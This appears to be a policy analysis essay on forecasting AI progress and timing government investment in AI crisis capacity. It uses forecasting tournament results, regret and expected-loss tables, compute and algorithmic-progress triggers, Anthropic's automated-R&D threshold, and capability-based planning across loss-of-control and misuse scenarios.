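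By contrast, participants overestimated progress in clean technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and clean technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on clean technology. Across all short-run questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

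Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend. Someone planning for AI can apply these results by asking several people instead of one and requiring a reason from anyone whose forecast departs from the trend.

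### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose views on long-range dangers to trust, but it did not. More of the questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

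A forecaster's score becomes informative over many forecasts, ideally about events with different causes. Researchers can check a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI against only one result, so luck could easily explain a good or bad score. But they can score the same forecaster every six months on predictions of what AI will be able to do six months later.

Even a long forecasting record can depend on a few events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, revisited questions from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which were not settled until 2022. They calculated how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage over other forecasters would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear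 weapon before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where expertise had not helped with shorter-range forecasts.

Survey estimates of when human-level AI will arrive can change a lot within a year, and they also depend on how the question is framed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues say that framing the same milestone differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of AI progress moved the first date.

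The framing effect makes the dates more doubtful than the shift toward earlier ones, since the researchers' answers to both questions moved earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI also shrank, from 50 years to five as of 2025, though the AI Futures Project's dates have moved back and forth by years. A planner can reasonably conclude that AI researchers now expect faster progress than they did. The survey gives much less reason to choose 2047 over 2116, and a plan that works for only one of those dates should not rely on the survey.

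### Attaching questions to scenarios

Scenarios for AI usually look years ahead, while forecasters have shown the most skill at predicting events only months away. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed using clusters of short-range questions to connect scenarios with forecasts. They report that the best tournament forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information, but that forecasts three to five years ahead become increasingly hard to tell from random guesses.

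Their example starts from four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. To see whether China was heading for the triumphant scenario, analysts would ask forecasters whether it would control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will China threaten American interests?" is too vague to pass this test. The question about Bostrom is precise enough, but it lets one man decide what counts as general intelligence.

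Scoblic and Tetlock want analysts to watch how the forecasts change, without waiting for the events themselves. An invented AI example shows how this could work. Suppose a planner considers two futures, slow and fast progress, and asks whether METR will report a 50% time horizon above 100 hours by the end of June 2027. She thinks the chance of a "yes" is *a* = 20% if progress is slow and *b* = 80% if it is fast. If forecasters put the overall chance at *f*, the probability they implicitly give to the fast future is

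*w* = (*f* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

A forecast of 50% implies that the two futures are equally likely. If the forecast rises to 65%, the implied probability of fast progress rises to 75%, and the planner learns this months before METR publishes its figure.

The outcome in the question has to be much more likely in one future than in the other. If *a* were 45% and *b* were 55%, a change in the forecast from 50% to 52% would move the implied probability from 50% to 70%, so a trivial forecasting error could look like important news. One of the questions about China has a similar weakness. Growth above 10% would be surprising even on the way to a triumphant China, so slower growth would be only weak evidence against that scenario. The formula also requires futures that exclude each other and cover every case, so it suits capability trajectories better than it suits the British scenarios, which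 overlap.

Scoblic and Tetlock compare a varied cluster of questions to a diversified share portfolio, in which no single mistake does much damage. This can fail for AI, as the 2022 tournament shows. A planner who had used its four AI questions as a cluster would have seen low probabilities on all of them and concluded that fast progress was unlikely. The questions covered different skills, but the answers all depended on the speed of AI progress, which the forecasters had misjudged.

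RAND and Metaculus have since turned the proposal into a procedure. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes how a team writes scenarios, breaks them down into drivers and observable signals, and turns the signals into forecasting questions. The team prioritizes the questions whose answers would be most useful for the decision. It revises the scenarios as forecasts change and re-examines its assumptions when an answer is surprising. The summary includes a map of questions about how AI agents on desktop computers will change the field, but no test of whether the procedure improves forecasts or decisions.

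Sarma and colleagues suggest asking conditional questions too, such as how AI capability would develop under different investment or diplomatic policies. They think officials have neglected forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their own actions would change that chance. Conditional questions are harder to score, because forecasters can check answers only for the policy a government adopts.

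## One decision about compute and algorithms, made both ways

Suppose that in December 2026 a government must decide whether to build AI crisis capacity, meaning the staff, legal powers and technical means to notice a dangerous AI incident, find its source and stop it. Building all of it takes 18 months. The government can wait, build everything now, or build in stages, starting with a small team and adding the rest when a trigger fires.

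Officials test the three plans against three futures for the next few years. In the takeoff future, AI takes over nearly all AI research and speeds it up. In the slow future, that does not happen, and the time horizon of the best models doubles less than once a year. The trend future covers everything in between. The losses are invented figures that combine the cost of the capacity with the harm from incidents.

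| Plan | Slow | Trend | Takeoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| Build now | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Build in stages | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

### With and without probabilities

The best plan for each future loses 0 if progress is slow, 10 if it stays on trend and 30 in a takeoff. Waiting loses 100 in a takeoff, so its regret there is 100 − 30 = 70. A government builds now whether it minimises its worst regret or its worst loss.

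Both results depend on including takeoff in the list of scenarios. If an official removed it as fanciful, the worst regrets would be 10 for waiting, 15 for building now and 5 for stages, making stages the best choice. Takeoff belongs on the list because the software feedback loop has a clear mechanism that nobody has measured well enough to rule out.

A government that prefers expected loss needs a probability *q* for takeoff. If it splits the remaining probability equally between slow and trend, the expected losses are

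- waiting: 10(1 − *q*) + 100*q* = 10 + 90*q*
- building now: 15(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 15 + 15*q*
- stages: 7.5(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 7.5 + 42.5*q*

If the remaining probability is split equally between the trend and slow futures, building in stages is best until *q* reaches 7.5/27.5, or about 27%, and building now is best above that. Waiting is never best. The threshold depends only moderately on the equal split. It would be 20% if all the remaining probability went to the trend future and 33% if it all went to the slow future. Waiting would be best only if slow progress were more than twice as likely as trend progress and the probability of takeoff were below 9%.

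Real forecasts fall on both sides of 27%. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would judge general AI to exist by 2030. Neither milestone is quite the same as takeoff, but a minister who believed the AI Futures Project would build now, and one who believed the tournament forecasters would build in stages.

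### If the trigger fires late

The staged plan loses only 50 in takeoff because the table assumes that the trigger works. Suppose instead that it fires too late for the government to finish building, and the loss is 90. Building now then becomes the better choice once the probability of takeoff exceeds 7.5/67.5, or about 11%.

Officials will usually be unsure whether a trigger would fire in time. If *r* is the chance that it fires late in a takeoff, the expected loss there is 50 + 40*r*, and the switch comes at

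*q* = 7.5 / (27.5 + 40*r*).

A government that puts the probability of takeoff at 20% should therefore build in stages only if it thinks the chance of a late trigger is below 25%. How reliably the trigger fires on time can matter as much as the probability of takeoff, and is easier to investigate.

### Lead time

London's planners found the level at which to decide on a new flood defence by subtracting the expected rise during construction. A time horizon grows by multiplication, so here the government has to divide:

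trigger level = level at which the capacity must be ready / 2^(lead time / doubling time).

The horizon grows 32-fold in 18 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, but only about 6-fold if it doubles every seven months. Suppose the government wants its capacity ready when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours.

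| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 630 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 18 months | 62 hours | 340 hours |
| 30 months | 6 hours | 100 hours |

If the government sets its trigger at 340 hours and the faster pace continues, the capacity will be ready almost nine months too late. If the government needs 30 months to get the capacity ready, perhaps because it has to pass a law first, the best public models were already well past the trigger for the faster pace in November, when they had a horizon of 27 hours.

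The measurements are also noisy. A trigger of 62 hours would have fired in February if officials had used the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee puts at 66 hours. METR's central estimate for the best public models had still not reached 62 hours in November. Firing early does less harm than firing late. After a false alarm, the government builds everything unnecessarily, a loss of at most 10 (the difference between 5 and 15 in the slow future), while a late alarm leads to a loss of 40.

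Outsiders also see the best models late. Zvi points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the company held its Mythos model back from February to June. A four-month gap lengthens the effective lead time from 18 months to 22 and lowers the trigger for the faster pace from 62 hours to 29. Models would pass that level within weeks, so at the pace of late 2026 building in stages hardly differs from building now.

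If the government shortens the lead time from 18 months to six, the two triggers in the table differ by less than a factor of two, and officials no longer need to know which pace is right. The first stage should therefore contain whatever takes longest, such as new legal powers and security clearances, even if those steps do little on their own.

Slowing AI down would also give more time, but the pauses under discussion are short. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days. One 90-day wait would cover a sixth of an 18-month lead time. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its delay, because the company is the only source for both the old and new dates.

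### What a compute threshold misses

Compute looks like a good basis for a trigger because data center construction is slow and visible, and a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Legislators have used it for similar reasons. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

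A legal compute threshold determines whose models the law covers. It works fairly well for the largest companies, whose training runs now exceed both thresholds, but less well for the companies behind them, which can reach the same capability with less compute each year as algorithms improve. The EU law allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

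Companies also improve models in ways that training compute measures poorly. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that much recent progress came from work after the main training stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and concludes that rules based only on training scale are likely to be incomplete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. California includes the compute developers use for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total, but not the compute a finished model uses when answering.

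A large jump in capability can also come from a training run of ordinary size. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos, speculates that Anthropic trained the model with about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what the long-run trend in compute would predict. If so, officials watching for an unusually large run would have seen nothing unusual. But the post acknowledges that the run may have been large by Anthropic's standards, in which case compute would explain part of the jump.

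Using compute to decide when to act is riskier than using it to decide whom a law covers. Suppose the largest training runs use 10²⁷ FLOP today and grow fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Officials decide they must act when effective compute has grown about 140-fold. They expect this to happen in 22 months, when the largest run will use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so they make that figure their trigger. If algorithms improve faster than expected, effective compute will grow 140-fold sooner, while the largest run is still well below the trigger.

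| Speed of algorithmic progress | Effective compute has grown 140-fold after | Largest run at that point (FLOP) | Trigger fires late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 22 months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 0 months |
| 2 times as fast | 16 months | 9 × 10²⁷ | 6 months |
| 8 times as fast | 6 months | 2 × 10²⁷ | 16 months |

The compute trigger works in the trend future but fails in takeoff, the future the government wanted it for. If this is its only trigger, the government should assume a loss closer to 90 than to 50 in takeoff, and build now if it thinks takeoff is more than about 11% likely.

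Compute is more useful for working out how large the capacity has to be. In the high-end scenario for 2030, a single training run is spread over about 15 giant sites, so a government that wants to be able to interrupt it needs the authority and contacts to reach all 15 at once. If construction by the end of 2027 falls short of what that scenario would require, officials can cancel the parts of the plan that only the largest runs would need.

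### Triggers for algorithms

Algorithms leave no such traces, and companies have reasons to hide them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of METR's report was redacted because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

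Access to the withheld evidence does not settle the question alone either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger for algorithms, which shows how hard it is to tell when such a trigger has been met. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

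In August the company reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

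On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this announcement on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. A document published with its newest model one day earlier had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

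If METR's suspicion is right, the trigger fired almost four months late, long enough for the time horizon to double, even though the people watching it had better data than any government. But by November Anthropic was also acting on a forecast. A trigger that requires proof from a finished model will fire late when models improve quickly, so a government might also choose to act when it expects the next model to cross the threshold.

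It would still need something to observe. Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest that officials revise their assumptions if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figures show how much depends on what "substantially automated" means. Claude's share in August was 26% if only work it led counts, but more than 90% if close collaboration counts too. On the narrower definition, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027.

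Surveys of staff make a poor trigger. People using Anthropic's best internal model told the company that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while METR found that the models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Records of what AI agents do are more informative. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Spending is another possible sign, though people can spend more on a tool without getting more from it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September.

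Measures of autonomy may give the clearest warning. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. A government could start building when a company reports the first such contribution. This depends on companies reporting, and OpenAI itself thinks labs should be required to publish such indicators. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate while their competitors stay silent, so they propose that the industry or the government agree on common measures.

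A reporting duty costs little compared with the whole capacity, and it directly affects the probability that the trigger fires late. If it cut that probability from 100% to 25%, the threshold at which the government should abandon stages would rise from 11% to 20%.

### RAND's advice

RAND's report reaches a similar position through different reasoning. Sarma and colleagues want the scenarios that officials build from forecasts to be plausible, serious and neglected. They also ask whether governments should lean towards early dates because being unprepared is worse than being prepared too soon.

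Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and everyone will see it. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared will have paid early for test facilities and expert staff that are useful anyway. But premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempt because of them. They add that, taken to extremes, the argument that acting late is worse than acting early can justify almost any precaution.

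In the invented example, if the only choice were between waiting and building now, building would be better only if takeoff were more than 6.7% likely (5/75). Making the catastrophe bigger does not by itself lower that threshold. If waiting lost 1,000 in takeoff and building now lost 930, the threshold would still be 6.7%, because the capacity would still prevent a loss of only 70. Someone who argues for a precaution by pointing to the size of a disaster also has to show how much of it the precaution would prevent.

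Sarma and colleagues would time policies differently depending on their subject. Governments would pay for research and training continuously, whatever the forecasts, and adjust labour policy when effects on jobs appear, although benefit systems take years to set up. They would base security measures, including AI crisis capacity, on what models can do before companies release them, and on the assumption that advanced AI will come early. Rachel Steratore, who co-wrote the report, said again in November that now is the time to prepare, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

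The report recommends concrete triggers but warns against treating them as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. Experts also argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. Xavier, by contrast, wants stricter controls to start automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appear.

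The history that Sarma and colleagues cite is weak evidence against automatic triggers, since no government had promised to do anything when AI passed an examination. Their concern about context is a stronger objection, because officials cannot foresee every way a measurement might be misleading. A sensible compromise is to automate the steps that are easy to reverse. The trigger could release money for hiring and equipment immediately, and require ministers to decide within 30 days whether to use emergency powers.

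### Planning by capability

The government still needs a way to decide what to build. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose working this out from scenarios. They ask what a government would have to be able to do in each scenario, then look for abilities that many scenarios require. American and British officials already plan for other emergencies this way.

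They criticise the usual method, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's security assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider too unlikely, which could exclude much of what AI might do.

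The team collected 28 scenarios of four types: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To get variety, it described each type by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations. It then listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, for example "contain" and "deployment". For each pair of capability and scenario, a rater decides

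- whether the capability would apply,
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time,
- whether anything else could replace it,
- how much it would help, and
- how much harm it would do to others.

Governments can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A cautious government can count the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. Mengesha and colleagues call this rule "no-regret", although it does not involve calculating regret. Another government can count only the scenarios in which a capability would change the outcome, or only those that threaten human survival.

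In a pilot with 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start with those two without first deciding how much risk to accept. The order changed when the team counted only decisive effects. Containing a model's deployment was decisive in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions.

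These results suggest that the staged plan could begin with naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking who would call whom at the AI companies, since both take few resources. Containment would come later, when the trigger fires.

The pilot also gives a reason to be wary of building crisis capacity in stages. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability independently had a 90% chance of being ready, a government would have all 12 only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The team also judged that governments could improvise hardly any of the 13. Half of the capacity may therefore be worth much less than half as much as the whole, which is another reason to estimate the loss from a late trigger as close to the loss from waiting.

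All of this depends on the judgement of a small team that rated each capability at most twice and presents the ranking as an illustration. The choice of scenarios also implicitly weights the capabilities. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards it too. Mengesha and colleagues reduce this danger by declaring their features in advance, but a different team would have chosen different ones. Their method sets no triggers, so a government would have to add its own.

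### Does planning for extremes divert money?

Critics can accept all the arithmetic and still object that the money would do more good elsewhere. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and a police force that loses staff to a crisis unit will catch fewer of them.

The objection is right that this cost exists, and the government should include it in the table. Suppose that building now takes money from work that would have prevented losses of 6 in every future, and that the staged plan gives up 2. The point at which building now becomes the better choice rises from 27% to

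11.5 / 27.5 ≈ 42%.

That large a change would alter the decision of anyone who gives takeoff a one-in-three chance. But proceeding in stages still does better than waiting at every probability of takeoff, so in this example the objection is a reason to start small rather than do nothing.

A government gives up less when the same capacity serves both purposes. Investigators who can trace a dangerous AI agent can also trace an ordinary fraud, and a list of emergency contacts at AI companies will be useful in a minor cyberattack. Sarma and colleagues say that planning for hard cases often produces tools that work in easier ones. This doesn't always happen, as Britain's influenza plans showed, so officials should ask whether they would have used each purchase in the past year.

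A government can justify most of its first stage by the incidents it already faces, but some purchases need a further argument. When Mengesha and colleagues compared scenarios that threaten human survival with those that stop at global catastrophe, they found that the threats to survival called for additional capabilities only to contain compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. These containment measures are the only ones for which the government has to argue about how likely takeoff is, and for which the 11%, 27% and 42% thresholds matter.
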